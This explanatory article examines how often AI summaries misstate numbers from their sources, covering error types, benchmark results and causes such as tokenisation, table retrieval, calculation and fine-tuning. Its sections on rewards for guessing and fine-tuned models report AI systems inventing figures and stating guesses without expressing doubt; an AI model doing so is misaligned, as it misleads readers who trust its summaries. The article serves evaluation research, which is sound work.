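# Measuring whether AI summaries keep the numbers in their sources right

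## What a wrong number in a summary is, and how often AI writes one

Automatic summarisation produces a short text that keeps the main content of a longer one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now summarise annual reports, clinical trials, court documents and news. Their summaries read fluently, but some contain statements that the original document does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. A wrong number is a hallucination that is hard to spot from the summary alone. "Revenue grew 18%" reads as well as "revenue grew 12%", so a reader has to check the original document to find out which is right.

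Few readers check a summary against its source, so researchers have built automatic methods that compare the two and look for errors. To judge those methods, one needs to know what counts as a wrong number and roughly how often one occurs. Published error rates range from zero to more than 90%, partly because the models differ and partly because the studies count different things.

### Faithful summaries and complete quantities

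The source is the document that a model summarises. A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it, whether or not the source is true. Suppose a company reports revenue of $3.4 billion and corrects the figure to $3.2 billion a year later. A summary of the original report that gives $3.4 billion is still faithful. If a model instead writes $3.2 billion because the corrected figure was in its training data, the summary is unfaithful even though the number is true.

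This narrow test is simple because a checker needs only two texts, but it penalises accurate outside facts as well as invented ones. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared summaries by people with summaries by five recent models. They argue that people tend to add outside facts deliberately, as context, while models tend to make them up. On a dataset of science news, the human summaries scored below the models' average when checked against the source alone, but their scores recovered once the researchers also compared the claims with outside knowledge. The narrow test is still usually the right one for numbers, because someone who reads a summary of an annual report assumes that the figures come from that report.

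A quantity consists of a number, its unit, what it measures, whom or what it concerns, and the period it covers. "$3.4 billion" can be right or wrong only as part of a claim, such as "The company's revenue in fiscal 2025 was $3.4 billion." A reader can check that claim, and an error in any of its parts makes it wrong.

### One source and six summaries

A short example makes the differences concrete. The source reads:

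"Revenue was $3.4 billion in fiscal 2025, up 12% from $3.04 billion in fiscal 2024. Operating income fell to $410 million from $455 million."

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, propose a metric for wrong entities, relations and quantities. One of the errors below, growth of 18% where the source has 12%, comes from their paper. The simplest checker compares digits by listing the numbers in the summary and flagging any that do not occur in the source.

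| Summary | What it is | Result of comparing digits |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew 12% to $3.4 billion in fiscal 2025. | Correct | Passes, rightly |
| Revenue grew 18% to $3.4 billion in fiscal 2025. | Fabricated number | Flags 18, rightly |
| Operating income fell about 10% in fiscal 2025. | Correct derived number | Flags 10, wrongly |
| Operating income was $455 million in fiscal 2025. | Context mismatch | Passes, wrongly |
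| Revenue was $3.4 million in fiscal 2025. | Scale error | Passes, wrongly |
| Revenue grew 12% to $3.4 billion in fiscal 2025. (Nothing else.) | Omission | Passes, wrongly |

The comparison flags only one of the four faulty summaries, the one with a fabricated number, which is a value that the source does not contain and that a reader cannot calculate from it. Its recall, the share of real errors that a detector flags, is therefore one in four. It also raises a false alarm on one of the two correct summaries, because the 10% in that summary is a derived number. The source does not state this figure, but dividing the fall of $45 million by the earlier $455 million gives 9.9%, which rounds to 10%.

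A checker that read units as well as digits would catch scale errors, which are values wrong by a factor of ten or more. But companies often print their accounts in thousands of dollars, so "$750,000" in a filing can mean a credit facility of $750 million. A checker that misses this will flag a summary that correctly says $750 million and pass one that wrongly says $750,000.

The context mismatch is harder to catch. The $455 million figure is in the source, and the summary gets its unit, company and line of the accounts right, but the year wrong. The source sentence about operating income doesn't name a year, so a reader has to infer it from the sentence before. A checker therefore has to work out what each value in the source refers to before comparing it with the summary.

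The omission has the same wording as the correct summary, and every number in it is right. It is an error only when this sentence is all the reader gets, because an investor would then learn that revenue rose but not that profit fell. Calling it an error requires a judgment about what the reader needed, which can't be made by comparing numbers.

Studies define these errors differently. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank BNY, uses ten categories to label errors in financial summaries, including "numerical error", "entity swap" (a fact attributed to the wrong company or person) and "temporal confusion". Under that scheme, the wrong year for the $455 million could easily be labeled temporal confusion and left out of a count of numerical errors. Studies also differ on rounding. The metric that Katwe and colleagues propose accepts any value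 within 5% of the original, so it would accept $3.5 billion in place of $3.4 billion, which a strict auditor might reject.

### A hand count from 2024

*Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (Cao, Raman and colleagues, 2024) counted wrong numbers directly, one number at a time. Its figures are out of date because the models are from 2023, but its method shows what a proper count involves.

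The researchers randomly selected 1,000 annual reports that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on Form 10-K. From each they took the section in which management discusses the year's results. These sections averaged about 17,000 words and 480 numbers, with more than half of the numbers appearing only in tables. Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1 wrote summaries of about 225 words with 11 numbers, while OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote about 420 words with only 6 numbers. Two other models, GPT-3.5 and one from Cohere, did so badly that the researchers left them out of the closer analysis. GPT-3.5 included no numbers in 831 of its 1,000 summaries. A summary without numbers can't contain a wrong one, so an error rate is more informative alongside a count of the numbers written.

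A program sorted the numbers in the summaries by whether they appeared in the report's text, its tables, both or neither. About 24% of the numbers in the two Claude models' summaries appeared in neither, compared with 8% for GPT-4. A digit comparison would have flagged all of these as errors, mostly wrongly. The researchers traced the absent numbers from Claude 2.0 and found that 86% came from ordinary operations such as rounding, subtracting or computing a rate of change. A number that does appear in the report can still be wrong in the summary. The researchers give the example of a profit of 75 million that is summarized as a debt of 75 million.

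So the researchers checked the numbers by hand. For each number in a summary, the protocol first collects every sentence of the report that contains the same value in any format, so "1M" matches "1,000,000". If one of these sentences matches how the summary uses the number, the annotator marks it as correct. If not, the annotator searches the whole report and records an error only if nothing there supports the number. The annotator then gives each error a type and a written explanation. The lead author did this for the summaries of 20 randomly chosen reports. The researchers had also tried using GPT-4 for the task, but it had trouble interpreting the statements.

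The protocol distinguishes four types of error:

| Type of error (share of all numbers checked) | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated number | 0.81% | 0.79% | 0% |
| Arithmetic error | 1.21% | 0.40% | 0% |
| Rounding error | 0.40% | 1.19% | 1.64% |
| Context mismatch | 2.43% | 1.59% | 3.28% |
| Total as published | 6.48% | 3.97% | 5.74% |

Context mismatch is the most common type for every model. In the example of an arithmetic error, Claude added loans of $300 million and $250 million and got $600 million. The source does not yield $600 million, so this could equally be called a fabricated number. The two types differ more in how the model arrived at the figure than in the figure itself. The three types that introduce a new value make up 2.4% of Claude 2.0's numbers, while 24% of its numbers were absent from the reports. This suggests that only about one absent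 number in ten was wrong. The comparison is rough, because the 24% comes from all 1,000 reports and the 2.4% from 20.

The hand-counted samples are too small to show whether GPT-4 or Claude 2.1 was more accurate. The percentages are consistent with 16 wrong numbers among about 247 for Claude 2.0, 10 among 252 for Claude 2.1 and 7 among 122 for GPT-4. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 11% for GPT-4 and from about 2% to 7% for Claude 2.1. The rates for the four error types also add up to 4.85% for Claude 2.0 and 4.92% for GPT-4, less than the published totals.

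There was also only one annotator, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. In the paper's own example of a context mismatch, the summary gave subscription revenue as 89% of 2018 revenue, while the report gave it as 89% of total revenue in both 2018 and 2017. Most readers would probably call that summary supported. With so few errors in the sample, a handful of such decisions would change the rates noticeably. "About 5%" is a fair description of the result for 2023 models, but the data don't justify adding a decimal place.

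### From a rate per number to a rate per summary

A low error rate per number can still mean that many of the summaries people read contain an error. If each number is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, a summary with n numbers contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For an error rate of 5% and 11 numbers, this is 1 − 0.95^11, or about 43%.

Using the error rates that Cao and colleagues published and the average count of numbers per summary, the formula puts the chance of at least one wrong number in a summary at about 52% for Claude 2.0, 37% for Claude 2.1 and 29% for GPT-4. GPT-4 had a higher error rate per number than Claude 2.1, but its summaries were less likely to contain an error because it wrote half as many numbers. It would lose this advantage if a user asked for more detail. When the researchers told GPT-4 to include key statistics and values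 from tables, it wrote 18.9 numbers per summary instead of 5.8. At the same error rate per number, that would raise the chance of at least one error to 67%.

The 43% figure rests on the strong assumption that errors are independent. A model that misreads a column heading in a table may put several figures in the wrong year at once, which concentrates the errors in a few summaries and leaves more of the others clean. With a 5% error rate and 11 numbers per summary, the average is 0.55 wrong numbers per summary however the errors are distributed. If no two errors ever shared a summary, 55% of summaries would contain one. If the 11 numbers in a summary were always either all right or all wrong, the share would be 5%. The 43% figure is near the top of this range, and clustering would make the true share lower. A study could show how much lower by publishing its errors for each summary.

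By the same formula, the error rate per number would have to be about 0.09%, or one in 1,100, for at most 1% of such summaries to contain a wrong number. A check of 20 reports with 250 numbers would be too small to distinguish a model with that error rate from one with a rate ten times as high.

### Rates for models of 2025 and 2026

Several studies have tested newer models specifically on numbers. Their tasks resemble summarisation but don't quite match the 2024 hand count, and the results depend heavily on what the model had to do with the number.

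Models make more errors when they calculate with values than when they look them up. *FAITH* (2025) tests models on values from financial reports that have a single checkable answer. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well overall but made errors on 10% to 20% of the items that took several steps of reasoning. *FinVerBench* (2026), a later benchmark, describes the same results as a fall from 95.6% accuracy on simple lookups to nearly zero on calculations with several variables, even for top models. The two accounts agree that calculation lowers accuracy but differ on how bad the worst cases are. This suggests that summarisers are fairly reliable when they copy numbers but not when they derive them, so a summariser's overall error rate would depend on how much it calculates. Roughly a fifth of the numbers that the 2023 Claude models gave were derived or rounded, a much larger share than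 for GPT-4.

The best models now rarely invent numbers, at least when a question openly invites them to. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, last updated in August 2026, asks models 204 questions about metrics that do not appear in the long document they are given. An agentic version of Claude Fable 5 avoided fabrication every time, GPT-5.5 in 98.1% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 96.6%. Other models from the same year did worse, with GLM-5.1 at 87.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 81.4%. A question gives the model a clear chance to reply that the figure is missing, but a summary does not. In the hand count, context mismatches, such as reporting last year's profit as this year's, also outnumbered fabricated numbers for all three models. A model could score perfectly on the missing-metric questions and still make this kind of error.

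The closest evidence on actual summaries by recent models is medical. *Faithful by Design* (2026) had annotators rate summaries of clinical trial records by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six dimensions. Unsupported claims were the biggest weakness, with a mean score of 1.55. Factual accuracy came next at 2.29, which the paper attributes to numerical results that were often imprecise or wrong. Statistical integrity scored higher, at 2.73, and the models generally conveyed statistical claims correctly when the record contained them. These findings suggest that the problem has persisted in models released since 2023. However, mean ratings can't be converted into a share of wrong numbers, and the factual accuracy score combines imprecise numbers with wrong ones, which are a more serious fault.

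Specialised models are not necessarily more reliable with figures. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), models with extra training on financial material fabricated figures in 82.5% to 90.8% of their outputs, compared with 5.4% for the same model before that training.

### What general measures add

Much larger datasets exist for faithfulness in general. Vectara, which sells a hallucination detector, runs a public leaderboard that tests models on summarising more than 7,700 articles from fields such as law, medicine, finance and sport. The detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5. When Vectara relaunched the leaderboard with harder articles in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then just released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok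 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for longer and more complex articles.

The leaderboard gives each summary one verdict, so one invented adjective counts the same as five wrong figures. It also doesn't separate numerical errors from other errors. At a hallucination rate of 10%, just under 1% of numbers would be wrong, a fifth of the rate for 2023, if each flagged summary had exactly one wrong number, every summary had 11 numbers and the detector missed nothing. The last condition is doubtful. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper from Vectara itself, reports that specialised detectors and language models acting as judges both still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately. A detector that missed wrong numbers would make every model look more accurate with numbers than it is.

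FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Google DeepMind (2024) built from 1,719 examples, measures whether answers stay true to a supplied document while giving users enough detail. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, each with a margin of error of about two points. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to the newsletter writer Doroshenko. At face value, even the leading model failed on almost a quarter of the examples.

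These measures give different failure rates for the same model. Gemini 3 Pro fails 31% of the time on FACTS Grounding and 13.6% of the time on Vectara's leaderboard. The gap is wider for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fails about 26% of the time on FACTS Grounding. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a hallucination rate of 6.65% for it on another Vectara leaderboard, which uses a language model as judge. The documents, tasks and judges all differ, so each rate depends on the test as much as on the model. Newer models do not always do better, and Gemini 3 Pro scored below its predecessor on FACTS Grounding.

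Human ratings offer a check on the automatic judges. Liu and colleagues had three crowd workers rate each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing who wrote it. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness than those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. The models' errors were especially common in claims that required reasoning or synthesis, which fits the finding that numbers go wrong in calculation. But this study, too, measured faithfulness as a whole and gave no separate figure for quantities.

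General measures may even mislead readers about which errors matter. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) sorted the faithfulness errors in summaries of whole books and found that 95% were additions with no basis in the book, while 5% misrepresented something that was there. For numbers in annual reports, Cao and colleagues found that between 40% and 67% of the errors that were assigned a type were context mismatches, which are real values in the wrong place. The two studies used very different sources and models, but the contrast is plausible, because a model writing a number in a summary will usually take one from the source, and the risk is that it takes the wrong one. A detector may score well on general benchmarks because it catches additions, but that ability is of limited use for catching a misplaced number such as the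 $455 million.

### How much of the problem is numerical

One more piece of evidence concerns the proportion of errors that involve quantities. Katwe and colleagues divided the errors in summaries from four domains into wrong entities, wrong relations and wrong quantities:

| Domain | Entities | Relations | Quantities | Average quantities per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 38.2% | 42.5% | 19.3% | 3.2 |
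| Medical | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.7 |
| Legal | 33.6% | 48.9% | 17.5% | 5.1 |
| Financial | 25.1% | 35.7% | 39.2% | 11.4 |

Quantities account for 39.2% of the errors in finance and for 17.5% to 19.8% in the other fields. This is probably partly because the financial articles contain more numbers, which gives a summariser more chances to get one wrong. They contain about 13 quantities per thousand words, compared with about 8 in the news articles, 6 in the legal ones and 5 in the medical ones.

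However, the shares come from an unusual set of summaries. The summarisers included BART and T5-small, two small models that predate the current chatbots, and the researchers added human summaries into which they had deliberately put errors, including swapped numbers. The financial and legal texts were news articles selected by topic, not filings or contracts. Multiplying Vectara's rate for a current model by 39.2% would not reliably give the share of financial summaries with a wrong number, because it would combine a detector's results for 2025 models with errors made by much weaker models and errors planted by people. The ranking of the domains is more believable than the percentages, because when a source contains many figures, more of the errors in its summary will be wrong figures.

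## Why language models still write wrong numbers

Researchers have proposed five main reasons why models write wrong numbers in summaries: they are trained on summaries that contain unsupported numbers, they represent numbers poorly internally, they struggle to find the right value in a long document, they calculate poorly, and they are graded in ways that reward guessing. These causes are separate from the number of figures in the source, which affects how many errors a summary can contain.

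These causes explain different errors. Bad training examples and rewards for guessing can explain fabricated numbers. Context mismatches, the most common errors in the 2024 hand count, more likely come from trouble finding values. Much of the evidence comes from small or old models, so it is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it goes wrong today.

### Training summaries that add facts

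Before chatbots, researchers trained summarisers on large sets of articles, each paired with a summary to imitate. One such set, XSum, contains 226,711 BBC articles. Its one-sentence summaries are the introductions that journalists wrote for the articles. These often give facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so a model that imitates them learns to add facts that aren't in the text it is summarising.

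In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three annotators check journalists' summaries of 500 articles and found unsupported content in 76.9% of the summaries. One summary gave 2016 as the year of a London mayoral election, though the article did not state the year. In *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) sorted this unsupported content by type. They found that 18.2% of the 500 summaries contained a number or quantity that was not in the article, and 35.9% contained an unsupported entity, such as a name. If the training data resembles this sample, nearly one in five of the summaries a model learns from contains a number that is not in the article.

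The models learned from journalists to add details that aren't in the source, but they lack the journalists' background knowledge. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 73.1% to 79.3% of the summaries by four models, about the same share as in the journalists' summaries. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but more than 90% of the models' additions were false.

Flawed training summaries are a poor explanation for context mismatches, however. Only 7.4% of the journalists' summaries misrepresented something that was in the article, compared with 16.9% to 19.9% of the models' summaries. For numbers, Chen and colleagues put the journalists' share at 0.5%. The models can't have learned to misplace numbers from examples that almost never did so. Today's chatbots learn mostly from general text and from feedback on their answers, so XSum itself is no longer relevant to them.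 But a model can still learn errors from flawed summaries when a company trains it further on its own examples.

### How models represent numbers

A language model reads text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, and it often splits a long number into several. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes two common approaches. Qwen models and early Llama models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. If a model with these longer tokens splits from the left, 3410 becomes 341 and 0 but 410 stays whole, so the last three digits are tokenized differently even though they are the same in both numbers. The paper cites experiments in which arithmetic improved when researchers split numbers from the right or into single digits.

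*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls tokenisation the main structural obstacle to representing numbers well. It attributes the well-known mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.9 to tokenisation.

*Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models* (White, 2022) is the only study that looked for this problem in summarisers. Summarisers of that period had an encoder, which turned the source into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which wrote the summary from them. White froze the encoders of eight summarisers and trained a small network to recover values such as "10.3%" from their vectors. If the network fails, the vectors probably hold little usable information about the value.

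The results were poor but uneven. Four of the eight encoders did worse than random vectors on percentages up to 99.9, but only one did on percentages up to 999.9. In another test, which asked for the unit, such as hours, even random vectors gave 99.5% accuracy. This suggests that the small network can solve much of the task without the encoder, which makes the results hard to interpret. White also assumed, but did not test, that a poor representation leads to wrong numbers in the summary.

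Newer work suggests that models hold more information about numbers than they use. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested whether seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could pick the larger of two numbers when only one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. A simple classifier could read the right answer from the models' internal states 93.5% to 98.9% of the time, but the models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Extra training on the task raised their average from 57% to 92%. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, scored 94% without that training.

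Similarly, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found highly accurate number representations throughout the models it studied. The precision of these representations determined how accurately the models did arithmetic.

These findings matter more for calculating and comparing than for copying. When Yuchi and colleagues estimated the sizes of two numbers from the internal states, the estimates could not show which was larger if the numbers differed by less than about 15%. Operating incomes of $455 million and $410 million would be too close to tell apart this way. But a summariser can copy "$410 million" by reproducing the digits and the word "million", without estimating how large the amount is.

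Models can also fail to copy text exactly, though mostly in conditions that don't arise in summaries. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) argues that the usual training doesn't guarantee that models will reproduce long runs of data exactly. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) cites a study in which leading models copied random strings almost flawlessly but failed on long repetitive ones. Given 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 in one case and 224 in another. Copying a dozen short numbers into a summary is much easier, so copying mistakes are probably a minor cause of errors.

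### Finding the right value

A summariser can copy every digit correctly and still pick the wrong number. Many numbers in an annual report appear only in tables. To use one, a model has to match it to a row label, a column heading and often a note such as "in thousands".

A table's shape can matter more than its size. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* cites a test using tables of 250 cells, in which GPT-4o retrieved information with 81% accuracy when the tables had 50 rows and 5 columns, but 43% when they had 5 rows and 50 columns. A likely reason is that a model reads a table as one long line of text, row by row, so in a wide table most values are far from their column headings. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

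*The Readout Shortcut* (2026) shows how a model might pick up a neighbouring number. It tested models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on arithmetic problems and put a wrong number at the end of the working, where the answer normally stands. The models copied that number as their answer in 87% to 95% of cases. When no wording marked the number as the answer, the rate fell to 45% or 26%, depending on the model.

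In a report, "operating income fell to $410 million from $455 million" presents two values in almost the same way, so the same tendency could cause a context mismatch. This inference comes from very small models doing sums, and larger models may be less prone to the error.

How well a model finds a number in a long text also depends on how the model is built. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) hid a seven-digit number in filler text up to 16 times as long as the texts used in training. Small models that could attend to the whole text found it 49.7% of the time, and a built-in copying mechanism raised this only to 54.8%. For models that attend only to a short window of recent text, the mechanism raised success from 14.3% to 99.4%. These results may not carry over to financial reports, because the filler text was neutral and a financial report surrounds each number with hundreds of plausible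 alternatives.

Two financial benchmarks test models on more realistic documents. On *Fin-RATE* (2026), which uses company filings, accuracy fell by 18.6% on questions that compare periods. On *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 48.6% on complex spreadsheets. Both results fit the idea that models struggle to connect a value with its place and period. However, both figures are taken from the literature review in *FinVerBench*, which misreports another benchmark.

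### Calculating a value

That benchmark is *FAITH*, the most direct test of calculation on real reports. It uses sentences from the management discussions in annual reports that S&P 500 companies filed in 2024. Each test blanks out one number, which models must restore from the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences. The main set has 2,406 blanks from 453 companies.

The original figures don't show the collapse that *FinVerBench* reports for top models:

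| What the model had to do | Items | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one table cell | 1,606 | 97.0% | 91.8% | 91.1% | 34.7% |
| Compare one measure across periods or categories | 635 | 82.6% | 94.0% | 90.4% | 40.9% |
| Combine two measures | 135 | 94.1% | 96.3% | 77.8% | 53.3% |
| Combine three or more, or take several steps | 10 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |

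*FinVerBench* gives 95.6% as the accuracy on simple lookups, but that figure is Claude's published accuracy over all items. The scores near zero belong to weaker models, mostly small open ones. Gemini did slightly better on the two simpler kinds of calculation than on lookups.

The hardest type has only ten items, too few for a reliable rate. In a smaller pilot set with eight such items, Claude got three right and Gemini six. Across both sets, Claude got 11 of 18 right and Gemini 15, so the best models of 2025 still made errors on multi-step calculations.

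The breakdown may also leave out the hardest items. The four types add up to 2,386 items, 20 fewer than the full set. The researchers assigned each item a type based on how the models that solved it described their reasoning, so they couldn't classify an item that no model solved. Gemini's overall score of 91.9% fits its scores by type only if it got all 20 wrong. Claude's scores by type imply an overall score of about 92%, not the published 95.6%, so at least one of its published figures must be wrong.

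Another bias probably favours the top models, because *FAITH* kept an item only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all labelled it answerable.

Many of the errors were in units or scale rather than arithmetic. Gemini gave the right value in 97.8% of cases but the right unit in only 93.1%. Llama 3.3 70B often wrote figures such as "$150" where the report had "$150 million". Correcting these scale errors alone would have raised its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

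In one case, the blank was a property fund's payment of $20.2 million for a 90% interest in a venture that had bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. To find the payment, a model had to:

1. work out the mortgage on the centre from a table, which gave $7.2 million as the share of the debt for an 18.1% stake, or just under $40 million in total
2. subtract the mortgage from the price, which leaves about $22.4 million
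3. take 90% of the result.

Gemini did this. Claude and GPT-4.1 took 90% of the full price and answered $55.9 million. Their multiplication was correct, but they had missed the debt in the table.

Newer models probably make fewer purely arithmetical errors. The review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* reports that training models to reason step by step dramatically improves their numerical performance. But Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, found that leading models needed excessive amounts of reasoning text even for basic calculations. A summariser that writes a growth rate without working it out first may not benefit from this training.

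Giving the model a calculator doesn't fully solve the problem either. *SepSeq* (2026) points out that the model still has to copy the right numbers into it. If the model enters last year's revenue as this year's, the calculator will return a precise but wrong answer.

### Rewards for guessing

Sometimes the source doesn't contain a figure that a summary would usually include. A careful writer would leave the figure out or say it is missing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that training and grading push language models to guess instead. OpenAI researchers led the work, and *Nature* published a version of it as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

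Their argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on a simpler task, telling true statements from plausible false ones. In full, the bound is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from being calibrated. The last two terms are often small. For a birthday there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining tends to keep δ low. If nothing in the training text reveals someone's birthday, no method can tell the true date from the others, so a model that states a date will usually be wrong. The researchers conclude that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there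 exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

This part of the argument applies only partly to summaries, because a model doesn't have to recall a company's revenue if the report it is summarizing states the figure. The comparison with birthdays fits only when the source leaves the figure out.

The second part of the argument is that most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess with a probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If a wrong answer lost c points, the average for guessing would be p − c(1 − p), and guessing would raise the average score only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human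 raters often prefer confident answers, so training on their preferences can reward a model for inventing a plausible answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

Models tend to state their guesses without expressing doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. When a question left out what it referred to and the model answered anyway, only 27 of 471 answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. These were general questions, but a summary that gives a guessed year for a figure without marking it as a guess would be a similar failure.

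In summaries, the pressure to guess exists only if graders or users reward a summary for looking complete, because a model can otherwise leave out a missing figure without noting that it is missing. As the HALC-Bench results showed, the best models of 2026 can avoid guessing despite such pressure when someone asks directly for a missing figure.

### Training a small model on financial text

In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu tested how further training changes a model's tendency to invent figures. They started with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further on a small set of examples. Their main comparison involves three versions:

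- the base model, without further training
- a finance model, trained on about 1,000 examples of financial summaries, key points and risk factors
- a numeracy model, trained on the same kind of examples plus about 500 questions and answers on finance and 2,000 calculations.

Each version summarised 240 short financial texts, 160 of them synthetic and 80 from real annual reports. Half of the texts contained absolute figures, such as amounts of money. The other half had no absolute figures, though some had percentages, so any amount of money in their summaries was invented.

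The fine-tuned models frequently generated amounts that were not in their sources, and often the same ones. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the finance model's outputs and "USD 1011 million" in 50% of the numeracy model's. Neither appeared in the base model's outputs. One source said that a company's data centre revenue had grown 142%, and gave no amounts. The base model repeated the 142%, but the finance model's output gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1038 million.

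Li and Liu call this template injection. The models seem to have learned that a financial summary contains revenue, growth and cash flow, and they supplied generic figures where the source had none. Li and Liu don't establish which training examples produced these figures. If the training summaries contained figures missing from their sources, the cause would be the same as with XSum.

A company could easily miss the problem because the finance model improved at other tasks. On a five-point automatic score, it rose from 3.8 to 4.9 at extracting key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 at extracting risk factors, while its score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6.

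Weak arithmetic can't explain the difference. In a separate test of 50 financial calculations, the base model got none right, yet it invented the fewest amounts of any version. A version trained only on calculations came within 1% of the right answer in 32% of cases.

#### How reliable the detector was

An automatic detector counted the errors at three levels, according to how hard they are to detect. Two annotators then labelled a sample of outputs by hand. The error rates below cover only the cases on which the annotators agreed, which probably flatters the detector:

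| Level | Example | Real errors missed | Correct items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: amounts with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 1.1% | 13.0% |
| 2: large amounts without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 46.6% | 3.8% |
| 3: claims that imply a quantity | "maintained stable debt levels" | 45.7% | 12.0% |

The detector missed almost half of the errors at levels 2 and 3. Of the 34 errors it missed at level 2, 32 were on texts without figures, so the published level 2 error rate of zero for those texts is far too low. At level 3, the annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and the detector often flagged phrases such as "remained stable" that the base model had repeated faithfully.

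Level 1 is the most reliable, but six of its seven false alarms in the sample came from amounts that the base model had copied correctly. The texts without figures are therefore the cleaner test, since they contain no amounts to copy.

#### Whether numeracy training made fabrication worse

Li and Liu conclude that numeracy training increases fabrication. At level 1, the detector flagged 82.5% of the finance model's outputs and 90.8% of the numeracy model's. (The paper's abstract gives 98% for the numeracy model, which doesn't match its results.) The detailed figures support a much narrower conclusion:

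| Source texts | Base model | Finance model | Numeracy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No absolute figures, synthetic (80) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| No absolute figures, real (40) | 2.5% | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Absolute figures, synthetic (80) | 0% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| Absolute figures, real (40) | 35.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |

The whole increase comes from the synthetic texts with figures. On the texts without figures, the rate was 96.7% for the finance model and 90.0% for the numeracy model. That difference of eight outputs out of 120 is too small to show that numeracy training helps, but it contradicts the claim that such training makes fabrication worse on every kind of text. The numeracy model's rate was also slightly lower on real texts with figures, although copied amounts make that result less certain.

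The increase on synthetic texts with figures may well be real. The base model had no flagged outputs there, so false alarms are an unlikely explanation. But the numeracy model's training also included 500 finance questions and answers, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the calculations.

The numeracy model had 3.5 times as many training examples as the finance model, so Li and Liu trained a control model on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. The detector flagged 64.6% of the control model's outputs. Li and Liu infer that more training of the same kind lowers the flagged rate by 17.9 percentage points and that the added finance and numeracy material raises it by 26.2 points.

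The control model was also faulty. In all 27 synthetic cases that the researchers inspected, it repeated one sentence pattern until it ran out of space, which left little room for inventions. They accept that this exaggerates the fall of 17.9 points. They say that the rise of 26.2 points is unaffected, but that can't be right, because both differences are calculated from the control model's rate of 64.6%. If the control model had finished its summaries, its rate would probably have been higher, and the effect of the added material would look smaller.

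#### What the experiment implies for larger models

On texts without figures, the detector flagged one of the base model's 120 outputs and 116 of the finance model's. This main result doesn't depend on the dispute over numeracy. The base model almost never invented amounts, but after fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples it nearly always did. This is direct evidence that fine-tuning can cause a model to fabricate numbers, which is a risk for any company that adapts a small model to its own reports.

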